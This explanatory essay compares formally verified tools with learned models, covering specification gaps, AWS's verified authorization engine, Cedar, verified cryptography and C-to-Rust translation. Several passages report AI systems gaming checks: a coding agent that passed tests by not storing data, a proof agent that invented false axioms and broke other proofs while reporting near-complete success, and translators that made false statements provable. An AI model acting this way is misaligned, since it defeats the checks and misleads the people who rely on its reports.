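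The table shows that a program written by models can improve quickly once someone has a good way to find its mistakes. It doesn't establish that Claude's compiler is now more reliable than GCC 4.5.0, because the 2011 tests included high optimization levels, where most of the difficult bugs are, and Claude's compiler does hardly any effective optimization. The versions and settings of Csmith may also have differed.

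### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a component fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and each test picks an input at random. The chance that *n* tests all pass is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a clean run would be surprising. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

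*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Regehr's 200,000 clean Csmith tests therefore put the failure rate below about 15 in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests, or about 15 nights of testing at the same rate. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Heakl and colleagues' model got 163 of 164 short programs right, so it could still fail on almost 3% of programs like them.

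The bound only applies to inputs like the ones in the tests. In 2011, Csmith couldn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion (functions that call themselves), so if a compiler passed every test from that version, you would learn almost nothing about how it handles them. Testing with random inputs is also a poor way to estimate the risk of an attack. Someone could have fed Lean's kernel millions of ordinary proofs without triggering the Collatz bug, but an attacker needs to find only one false proof that the kernel accepts.

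Small failure rates add up when a step runs often. A step that is 99.9% reliable gets through 1,000 independent uses without an error only about 37% of the time:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the shop wants a 95% chance of handling a million permission checks without a mistake, the step can fail no more than about once in 20 million uses. Showing this by testing alone would take nearly 60 million tests without a failure. A proof of the one-line permission rule covers every request. The shop would still have to test the code that passes the customer's identity to the rule, because Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest the bugs would be there.

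Uses are often not independent. A deterministic compiler that translates the same file 1,000 times produces the same output each time, so if one translation is wrong, they all are. A model that misreads one invoice from a supplier may misread all of that supplier's invoices. For the same average failure rate, this clustering makes error-free months more likely, but months with errors have more of them on average.

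Small samples can also hide real differences. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Roughly 300 of them came with Lean code, and none of those have been retracted. OpenAI has retracted three of the other 420 or so because of a sign error, a rate of 0.7%. Zero retractions in 300 papers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Lean code probably does make a paper more reliable, but these retractions are too few to show it.

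None of these studies shows whether verified tools are more reliable than learned models in general. Yang and colleagues measured wrong translations per random program, Lebar counted suspected bugs per afternoon, and Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs in three prototypes. The tasks and the consequences of failure also differ, since an invalid instruction stops a build while a duplicated packet can overwrite an address without warning. To choose a component for reading refund requests, the shop would have to run the candidates on the same sample of its own messages and record what each mistake would have cost.

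## Whether the specification says what was wanted

The arguments for verified tools and for checking a model's output both assume that somebody has written the right specification, and a proof checker can't confirm that they have. Sorting a list of numbers is a good example because almost everyone thinks they know what it means.

### Sorting a list

Suppose the shop wants to sort its order totals from lowest to highest. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay about telling an AI what to build, recommends running a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checking this property each time:

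for every position *i* except the last: *result*[*i*] ≤ *result*[*i* + 1]

A function that always returns an empty list passes the test, since an empty list has no neighbours to compare. So does one that always returns [7, 7, 7]. The essay offers this test as an improvement on fixed examples, such as checking that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], but that fixed example would have caught the function that returns an empty list.

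The specification also has to require that the result is a rearrangement of the input. Requiring the same values isn't enough, because [3, 1, 3] could then become [1, 3] and the shop would lose an order. Each value must appear equally often in both lists:

for every value *v*: *count*(*v*, *result*) = *count*(*v*, *input*)

These two conditions allow exactly one answer for any list of numbers, but they leave out things the shop cares about. A program could meet both by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different totals have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. The program could also run out of memory, or overwrite the original list while another part of the service was using it.

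The shop could add a condition for each of these problems, but no tool can report a requirement nobody has thought of. According to an essay from Imperial College London, a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

### The model gap and the intent gap

A proof is about a formal model (a mathematical description of a program and the machine it runs on), not a learned model. The model gap is the difference between this description and the real program in the real world. The intent gap is the difference between the specification and what people wanted. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use "model gap" mainly for wrong assumptions about the environment and call the intent gap the "requirement gap". They point out that a proof can't close either gap, because it takes the formal model and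 the specification as given.

In the main example, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent saved only a seed (a starting number) and recalculated each value when it was requested. This method would fail on data such as customer addresses, which can't be recalculated from a seed.

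Both gaps contributed to this failure. The requirements never stated that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and the tests assumed predictable values. Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to write down the missing requirement.

The agent got past tests rather than a proof, and a formal specification might well have stopped it. An obvious specification would require that after someone saves *v* under a name, looking up that name returns *v* until someone saves something else there. This must hold for every possible *v*, so the agent's trick would fail. But a store that loses everything in a power cut could still meet this specification, because it doesn't mention crashes. Even a proof that data survives a crash may assume that the disk writes data when instructed to, which some disks don't.

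### Formal models that don't match the code

LLMs can write a formal model that looks right but describes a different system. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs the code of eleven real systems and asked for formal models in TLA+, a language for specifying systems where several computers or threads act at once. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes the team's 2026 rerun with newer LLMs. To measure conformance, the team recorded the real systems running and split the recordings into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. They checked whether the formal model allowed each step.

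The leading LLMs scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on a separate check of properties that each system should have, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock at once. When the team asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep its servers in agreement, it more or less reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which has little to do with Etcd's code.

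Claude Sonnet made two mistakes in its formal model of ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by voting. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the formal model kept both, so a server could be voting for two candidates at once. When a message arrives from a later round of voting, the real code moves to that round before handling it, but the formal model ignored such messages. The second mistake is probably worse for someone looking for bugs. Extra votes tend to cause false alarms, but ignoring messages can keep the formal model from reaching states that occur in real elections, and a proof can't reveal bugs in those states.

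These scores are for LLMs without specialized tools. The same team is building an agent called Specula, which gets full marks for conformance and for the required properties on all the current tasks. The best conformance score for Etcd in the 2025 paper was 15%, so progress has been quick. But full marks still mean only that the formal model agrees with the recorded steps. In one run, the recordings didn't include one of the lock operations, so the team had nothing to compare with that part of the model.

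Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have a fixed translator produce the formal model from the code. As a less demanding check, they suggest turning the formal model into a program and running both it and the original code on the same generated inputs. For a concurrent design, they accept a simplified, handwritten model, as long as somebody shows that the code's relevant behaviour fits it.

A fixed translator needs a formal definition of the programming language. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from Galois, a company that specializes in formal verification, complains that there are dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, of memory and of how threads interact. Proofs that use different definitions are hard to combine, even if AI makes the proofs easy to produce. Galois wants a single shared definition for each major language, along with verified compilers and translators.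 Experts could then examine one definition of C carefully, although a mistake in it would affect every proof that used it.

### Specifications that don't match the intent

Most of the evidence on the intent gap comes from mathematics, where a textbook records what the author meant. A small change in wording can make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that, under certain conditions, a function has a highest point, meaning that there is one point at least as high as all the others. If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes that for every point there is one at least as high. This is always true, because every point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both as valid statements, and a proof of the trivial one could pass for a proof of the theorem.

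Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the original mathematics is wrong in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions, changed each one to make it false, and had LLMs translate both versions into Lean. One false step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 3² × 5 = 45. Kimina, a small model trained for this kind of translation, made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is impossible and Lean can prove anything from it, including the wrong answer. When the step had the right answer, Kimina correctly made *x* a real number.

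All four specialized models often turned false steps into provable statements, and the one that handled correct steps best generally did this most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. Software specifications can have the same problem. If the precondition of the shop's refund function requires an order to be both delivered and not yet shipped, Dafny will accept any code for that function. Programmers would notice the mistake only when other verified code tried to call the function.

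Feedback from the checker can encourage such changes. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied two LLM judges that they meant the same as the original. (An earlier version of the paper gave 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real translation errors. When the team gave GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages and no other tool, the number of faithful translations rose from 45 to 127, but the number that Lean accepted and the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

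*LeanSide* (2026) found something similar with students' proofs. Experts judged the Lean translation unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. One common reason was that the system corrected a student's small slip so that the step would pass Lean's check.

Newer models have made this much less of a problem for textbook mathematics. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same 227 statements in one attempt each, and a judge accepted 83% of each model's translations. A review of the 54 rejections found only four real translation errors. Most of the other rejections came from the judge's mistakes or from faults in the original statements. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

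A proof of the right theorem can also differ from the argument that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. The theorem is still proved, but Lean hasn't checked the argument in OpenAI's paper. Similarly, a proof about the shop's refund code wouldn't show that the written explanation of the code was right.

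### Specifications for programs

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested how well LLMs write specifications for 581 programming contest problems. The LLMs wrote the specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and didn't have to write the programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models succeeded on 51.1% to 57.8%.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with a simpler task, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there:

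| | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition on the input** | Each entry must be larger than the one before, so the proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers | The list may be unsorted, so a correct binary search fails the check |
| **Condition on the output** | −1 is never allowed, so a correct program fails the check | Any position with the right number will do, even if it isn't the first |

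A team will probably notice if a correct program fails the check. It is much less likely to notice that the input condition is too strict or the output condition is too loose, because the proof then succeeds.

To find these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program and ran it on known right and wrong cases. Some cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs that had passed the official tests. The hacks exposed mistakes that the official tests missed. An LLM judge missed 26% of the failures this method caught, so asking another model to review a specification is a poor substitute for testing it.

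These results are from May 2026, and the newest models would probably do better. But contest organizers describe their problems unusually carefully, specifying the valid inputs and required outputs. The shop's staff are unlikely to describe their refund policy as precisely.

### Short, shared and tested specifications

Defenders of proofs can reply that many useful specifications are short. A specification for sorting numbers needs only two lines, while a fast sorting program is longer. The main theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. For some very limited tasks, people can close both gaps. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the output must be (*x* + *y*) mod 256. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and everyone agrees on the right answer for each. Correct outputs still don't establish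 the circuit's speed or power consumption.

A specification can also be checked using an older program that people already trust. *VerusEval* (2026) tests LLM-written specifications using a reference program and its specification. The new specification should accept the reference program's outputs and reject wrong outputs and invalid inputs. The shop could do this with an existing refund system, though any bugs in the old system would then count as correct behaviour.

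Teams can also reuse specifications. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives two examples for a payment system: money can't disappear during a transfer, and the system can't charge for a transaction twice. A team can write these rules once and check the code against them whenever it changes. Careful review is easier to justify for a rule that will last for years than for one version of the code.

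Anyone can test a specification by looking for bad outputs that it allows. For the sorting example, the shop could take the input [3, 1, 3] and try the outputs [ ], [1, 3], [3, 1, 3] and [1, 3, 3]. Only the last should pass. The empty list exposes the missing condition in Imperial College London's test without anyone having to understand the sorting code.

Trying to prove a specification can also expose mistakes in it. Xena discusses Axiom Math's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no known claim by anyone to have checked all the most difficult definitions, and describes the successful proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, the theorem would have been false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. A successful proof is weaker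 evidence for most software specifications, because a specification that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one.

LLMs can write some specifications reliably enough to be useful. In Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar*, a former sceptic describes building a tool that asks an LLM how each function in a C program uses memory. The LLM writes the answer as a formal specification, and another tool tests it by running the function on generated inputs. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, wrote passing specifications for 28 of 31 functions on its first attempt and for 30 within three attempts. The author still finds LLMs "clumsy and inelegant" but thinks they may be the only practical way to do some of this work.

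This result is compatible with Galois's call for shared definitions. Nobody wants a C program to use memory after releasing it, so the intent is the same for every program, and the testing tool already has a definition of safe memory use. An LLM that has to specify the shop's refund policy can't rely on a shared intent or an existing definition.

People therefore still need to read the specification, and software can make this easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each condition in a Lean theorem to the assumption it represents in the source paper, and marks any condition the paper doesn't state. An author can check the theorem condition by condition without reading the proof. The shop's manager could review a refund rule in the same way, with each formal condition next to the policy sentence it came from.

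### The four steps of the web service

Compiling the shop's C code is the easiest of the four steps to specify, followed by permissions, parsing and summaries:

| Step | What a specification can require | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The compiled program behaves as the C definition allows | The definition is large and leaves out running time |
| Checking permission | Only the customer who placed an order can open it | The shop has to decide on exceptions |
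| Parsing a message | Every message in a fixed format has one defined meaning | Free text can be ambiguous |
| Summarizing a complaint | The summary is two lines long and mentions the right order | Nobody can fully define a good summary |

The permission rule is much shorter than the definition of C, but compiling comes first because thousands of people have already argued about what C programs should do. The shop has to decide alone whether support staff, or someone who received the order as a gift, should be able to open an order. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often discover such requirements only when something happens. For example, a manager may realize that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Once the shop has decided on an exception, though, it can write it down and a fixed program can apply it.

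How well parsing can be specified depends on what the shop lets customers send. If they fill in a fixed form, the shop could require that writing out any request in the form's format and then parsing it gives back the same request, which is as simple as the rule for compression. If they send free text, the correct parse is whatever the customer meant, and the shop may have to ask them.

Summaries are different because even the people who read them can't state a complete rule for what to include. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked, that her son cut his hand on it but is fine, and that she wants another one. "Lamp arrived cracked, customer wants a replacement" is a good summary for the person who sends out replacements, but it omits the injury, which the person responsible for product safety needs to know about.

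The shop could respond by requiring summaries to mention injuries. The next customer might threaten to sue, or need the replacement before a birthday on Friday. Each new rule would help, but the staff would keep finding details that mattered for reasons they hadn't thought of. Krentsel and colleagues call intent "partially tacit", meaning that people can often judge an example more easily than state the rule behind their judgement.

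A clear request doesn't solve this. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes specifying a task from specifying how to check the answer. "Summarize this complaint in two lines for the support staff" is a clear task, but it doesn't establish whether a checker should accept a summary that leaves out the birthday.

The shop could train another model on summaries that staff had approved or rejected and use it as the checker. Krentsel and colleagues point out that such a checker could match every past judgement and still differ from people's judgement of a new case. It might be a useful filter, but proving that a summary satisfied it would show only that the second model accepted the summary.

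Parts of the step can still have exact rules. A fixed program can check that the summary fits on two lines, that its order number belongs to the customer, and that any amount of money in it also appears in the complaint. But a summary that gave only the correct order number and "customer is unhappy" would pass all three checks and be almost useless.

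## Four steps where the choice has been made

### Permission decisions at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has the same permission problem as the shop. Whenever a customer's program reads a file or starts a server, an authorization engine checks the request against rules the customer wrote. AWS says the engine handles over 1.2 billion requests a second. A learned model that got 99.99% of them right would make over 120,000 wrong decisions a second. The realistic options were to keep the existing engine, a fixed Java program, or replace it with a verified one.

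The existing engine worked, but after about ten years its developers found it hard to be sure that a change wouldn't alter a decision for some customer. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe the four years they spent building a replacement in Dafny. Nobody had a formal specification of the old engine, so they worked one out from its code and documentation. The central part is short:

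- If any matching rule denies the request, the answer is no.
- Otherwise, if any matching rule allows it, the answer is yes.
- If no rule matches, the answer is no.

Wildcards are harder, as in a rule that covers every file matching "photo-*.jpg", where the star stands for any characters. The specification handles a star by trying two possibilities: the star is finished, or it absorbs one more character. This specification is easy to read, but its running time can grow exponentially. The production version's running time grows only with the square of the length, and Dafny checked a proof that the two versions always give the same result.

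The service needed Java, but Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, so the team wrote its own compiler. That compiler has not been proved correct. The team tested it on random programs against Dafny's existing compilers, and engineers who knew the old engine could review the Java it produced.

Throughout 2023 the team ran the new engine in the background of the live service while the old engine still made every decision. They compared the engines' answers, at first for 0.1% of requests and eventually for all of them. They found seven mismatches, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or the tools. In one case the team had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the proofs simple, so the two engines could disagree about a rule that expired half a second past noon. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.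 It took over in 2024 and makes decisions three times as fast as the old engine.

At this scale, even 10¹⁵ requests without a mismatch don't rule out errors. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10¹⁵ requests, which at a billion requests a second is up to one wrong decision about every four days. The team also needed the proof because it covers requests that never came up in testing.

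Only about a third of the effort went into the specification, the code and the proofs. The compiler took another third and testing took the rest. Dafny's solver could also fail on a proof after an unrelated change. Most changes broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team fixed much of this problem by writing out steps it had left to the solver. In one text-handling module, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

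### Cedar

Companies that build their own applications can use Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permission rules. The shop's rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"OpenOrder",
  resource
)
when { resource.customer == principal };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. If a policy causes an error, for example by misspelling an attribute's name, Cedar ignores it. This is safe for a `permit` policy, but ignoring a `forbid` policy could let a stranger open an order. Cedar therefore comes with a validator that checks policies in advance against a list of existing attributes.

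*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to benefit from proofs with less work. The team wrote a formal model of Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved several properties of it, including that a `forbid` policy always wins. They wrote the production version separately, in 15,693 lines of Rust, because Lean has few libraries and few engineers know it. Nobody has proved that the Rust code matches the formal model, so the team uses differential testing to compare them, running millions of random policies and requests on both every day.

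Purely random inputs would be almost useless, since most policies would mention things that don't exist. So the generator first creates a set of attributes, then data that fits them, then policies about that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just "true" or "false", and the team had to add another generator for more interesting ones.

Writing the formal model and its proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21. Ten of those 21 came from comparing the Rust code with the formal model, and sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected a valid internet address. Testing also missed some bugs. The Rust code once implemented Cedar's `in` operation incorrectly, but the test generator never produced an input that triggered the bug. This bug was serious because `in` decides things like whether a user belongs to a group. Another bug could make the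 validator run forever. Testing had almost no chance of finding it, but the team found it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

The main AWS engine has a stronger guarantee than Cedar because Dafny checked the code that the team then compiled. Cedar's team could write ordinary Rust, but their proofs don't apply directly to the program that makes the decisions. The shop can download Cedar for free.

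Cedar is also fast. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, compares it with OpenFGA and Rego, two other open-source permission systems. Cedar's median decision was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA's and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego's. In an example based on shared documents, Cedar took 4 to 5 microseconds. Cedar's own developers ran these tests, and OpenFGA's developers had not optimized its in-memory version.

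Since March 2026, AWS has used Cedar to control AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), an administrator can describe a rule in ordinary language and have the service convert it to Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that an LLM writes the policy, the validator checks it, and an analysis tool turns it into a logical formula to look for mistakes. For example, the tool reports that a refund policy requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never allow anything. Cedar's fixed engine, which the agent can't override, then decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead.

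The analysis can't tell that a manager who typed $500 meant $50. The engine also relies on the facts it receives. In one of AWS's examples, a discount requires a "Platinum" customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the agent can't change, but the agent supplies the quantity. If the agent reports 60 items when a Platinum customer ordered 6, the engine will approve the discount unless something else checks the order.

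### Arithmetic for encrypted connections

When a customer opens the shop's website, the browser and the server agree on a secret key by doing arithmetic with very large numbers. In one common method, Curve25519, every result is the remainder after division by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Processors mostly handle 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces and carry digits between them.

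Ordinary division would be slow, but this prime allows a shortcut, which is easier to see with 13 = 2⁴ − 3. Since 16 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 13, you can replace each 16 in a number with a 3:

100 = 6 × 16 + 4 → 6 × 3 + 4 = 22

22 = 1 × 16 + 6 → 1 × 3 + 6 = 9

The remainder is 9. When the divisor is 2²⁵⁵ − 19, each 2²⁵⁵ can be replaced with 19 in the same way. If a programmer forgets a carry between two pieces, the answer may be wrong for only a few inputs out of 2²⁵⁵, which random testing would almost never hit.

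Experts used to write cryptographic arithmetic code by hand for each prime and each type of processor. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues instead wrote general algorithms once and proved them correct in Rocq. Their system, Fiat Cryptography, takes a prime and produces C code specialized for it. The generated code matched the speed of the fastest C code known at the time.

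BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, replaced some of its handwritten code with this verified output, which then reached Chrome, Android and the network company Cloudflare. *Fiat Cryptography*, a presentation by the project, estimates that browsers now use its generated code for probably over 95% of their HTTPS connections.

The proof doesn't cover changes people make to the generated code by hand. BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography*, a note that accompanies the files, mentions that its developers made some changes of this kind. *GCD* (2026) describes a weaker connection between proof and code in another part of the library, where handwritten C calculates greatest common divisors. Someone copied the algorithm into Fiat Cryptography and proved the copy correct, but no proof connects the copy to the C code, so a later change to the C could introduce a bug without affecting the proof.

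HACL\* covers more of the work, including the encryption itself. Its developers wrote and proved it in F\*, a language designed for proofs, and a compiler turns most of it into C. Firefox and Linux both use the result. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports on nine years of the project. It generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of F\*. The generated code relies on another 1,800 lines of unproved C. The developers twice found a mistake in a specification. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, for example in code for processors that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in distributed systems.

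### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux, a newer library from the company Cryspen, mixes verified and unverified code and has had more trouble. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), an unverified fallback for some ARM processors passed the wrong arguments to a function. The library then calculated wrong SHA-3 hashes (short fingerprints of data), which in turn led to wrong shared keys and invalid signatures.

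In February 2026 Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The security firm Symbolic Software replied with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which identifies three. Two are in the specification of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers.

The easiest to follow concerns decompression. ML-KEM squeezes numbers between 0 and 3,328 into a few bits and later expands them again. For a number *x* stored in *d* bits, the standard requires:

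(3329 × *x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down

Adding 2^(*d*−1), half the divisor, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for compression. For a single bit, the standard turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665, while the specification turned them into 832 and 2,496. Testing the specification on 0 would have revealed the error. The Rust code was right, so any real attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed.

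The third bug was a false lemma (a smaller result used in a proof) that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. According to Symbolic Software, libcrux's build accepted the relevant file without checking it. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, so F\* never attempted the proof and nobody saw a failure. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the file as fully verified.

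None of these three errors could directly harm a user, because the running code was correct. But if Symbolic Software's account of the build is accurate, the documentation promised a proof that nobody was running, which is a serious fault in a product whose selling point is proofs.

Symbolic Software (2026) also reported two places where libcrux's signature code departed from the official standard, and Cryspen fixed both in March. One of them let the library accept signatures containing values above the allowed maximum (GitLab, *libcrux-ml-dsa*). In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software and is a party to the dispute, but found the same types of failure in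 AWS's verified cryptographic library, where they were better managed. The two projects differed in how clearly the developers documented what the proofs covered and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

Proofs still find errors in cryptographic code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug in a Rust version of SHA-3. Some programs ask for a long output in several calls. If one call stopped partway through an 8-byte block, the next could overwrite bytes it had just produced. A single call always worked, so simple tests would pass. The attempt to prove the code correct exposed the bug, although the library's developers found it independently by differential testing.

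AI has made such proofs much cheaper. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an agent running Claude Fable 5 to prove an existing Rust implementation of Curve25519 correct without changing its code. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $467. The developers' own proof had taken three people five months, but the agent had an advantage because it started with the main specifications and a library of basic facts.

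An earlier version of the system reported finishing 97.1% of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the agent had made up, and all but one of those axioms were false. Another five broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions prohibited both, but software enforced only the rule against changing the specification, which the agent followed through all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks for the other rules. When they gave the same model a fresh start, it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been capable of doing the work without made-up axioms.

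Generated and verified code was the right choice for cryptographic arithmetic because mathematicians can specify the answer exactly and the work of proving the code correct is spread over billions of connections. A buyer should still ask which files the proofs cover and whether the build checks them.

### Moving C code to Rust

C programs can read and write memory they shouldn't, and Galois notes that these errors make up as much as 70% of the security bugs in Chromium, the browser Chrome is built on. Rust's compiler prevents nearly all of them, so many organizations want to move their old C code to Rust. They can translate it with a fixed-rule tool, such as c2rust, or with an LLM.

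Take a C function that adds up the first *n* entries of a list:

```
int total(int *a, int n) {
  int s = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
  return s;
}
```

The argument `a` is a pointer, which gives the place in memory where the list starts but not how long the list is. If a caller passes an *n* that is too large, the function reads whatever comes after the list. c2rust keeps the pointer, so the first line of its translation looks roughly like this:

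```
unsafe fn total(a: *mut i32, n: i32) -> i32
```

The word `unsafe` allows operations that Rust's compiler can't check. The translation behaves like the original, including its problem with a large *n*. If a team stops here, its Rust program still has most of the risks of C.

An experienced Rust programmer would write this instead:

```
fn total(a: &[i32]) -> i32
```

Here `a` is a slice, which carries its own length, and Rust stops the program if it tries to read past the end. An LLM can easily make this change. But the function no longer takes *n*, so every call to it must change too. A call that summed the first 20 entries of a list with room for 100 must now pass a slice of exactly those 20. No rule that looks only at `total` can update the calls, and a model that edits them one at a time might get some wrong.

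DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in 2024 to automate this translation. DARPA wants Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write, which rules out c2rust's output. Galois, which is working on the programme, expects LLMs and formal methods to do better together than either would alone. The LLM would write natural Rust, and formal methods would check that it does the same thing as the original C.

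Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler combination in *C2SaferRust*. They translated seven real C programs with c2rust, cut the results into small pieces, and had an LLM rewrite each piece in safer Rust, running the program's tests after each rewrite. The final programs passed all the tests. They had up to 38% fewer raw pointers and up to 28% less unsafe code, so most of the unsafe code remained, though current models would probably remove more.

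An LLM can also write a script that makes the changes. The team can then read the script's rules before running it, try it on a few files, and run it again if the code changes in the meantime.

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) compared LLM-written scripts with direct LLM edits in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*. They gave an LLM a few examples of code before and after a change and asked it to write a Python program that would make the same change elsewhere. They ran each program, showed the LLM its mistakes, and let it try again. For 7 of 16 kinds of change, the resulting program made no wrong edits. For the other nine, it made mistakes, but fewer than an LLM that edited the code directly. The models are two years old, so the gap may have changed, but a script still takes almost no compute to run on each additional file.

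Unlike AWS and the browser developers, teams that move C to Rust haven't settled on one answer. c2rust suits a team that needs the same behaviour today and can improve the code later. A team that wants safe Rust needs a model for at least part of the work, because the translation requires working out what each pointer was for.

### A collision-avoidance table becomes a neural network

In the aircraft case, engineers started with a fixed table for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and proposed replacing the table with learned models. The system uses the distance and direction of another aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and a few other measurements to choose one of five pieces of advice: turn left or right, gently or sharply, or carry on because there is no conflict.

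The developers of an aircraft collision avoidance system calculated the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the table at about 600 million numbers, which take up over 2 GB. A phone can easily store that much, but it is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so they trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores. A later version used 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

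These networks are learned models, but they have little else in common with an LLM. Each one takes five numbers and returns five scores, always the same scores for the same numbers. The table gives a right answer for every situation it contains, but a network can give strange advice in situations that fall between those, or smooth over abrupt changes in the table.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked some of this behaviour in *Reluplex*, named after the proof tool it introduces. The networks consist of simple units that calculate max(0, *x*), so a unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. To see how a proof can work, take a network with two units:

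*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never more than 1 when *x* is between 0 and 3. The first unit always passes on *x*, because *x* isn't negative. That leaves two cases for the second unit:

- If *x* is less than 1, the second unit gives 0, so *y* = *x*, which is less than 1.
- If *x* is 1 or more, the second unit gives *x* − 1, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

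The claim holds in both cases, so it holds for every *x* in the range. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex makes this manageable by splitting a unit into cases only when it can't settle the question otherwise.

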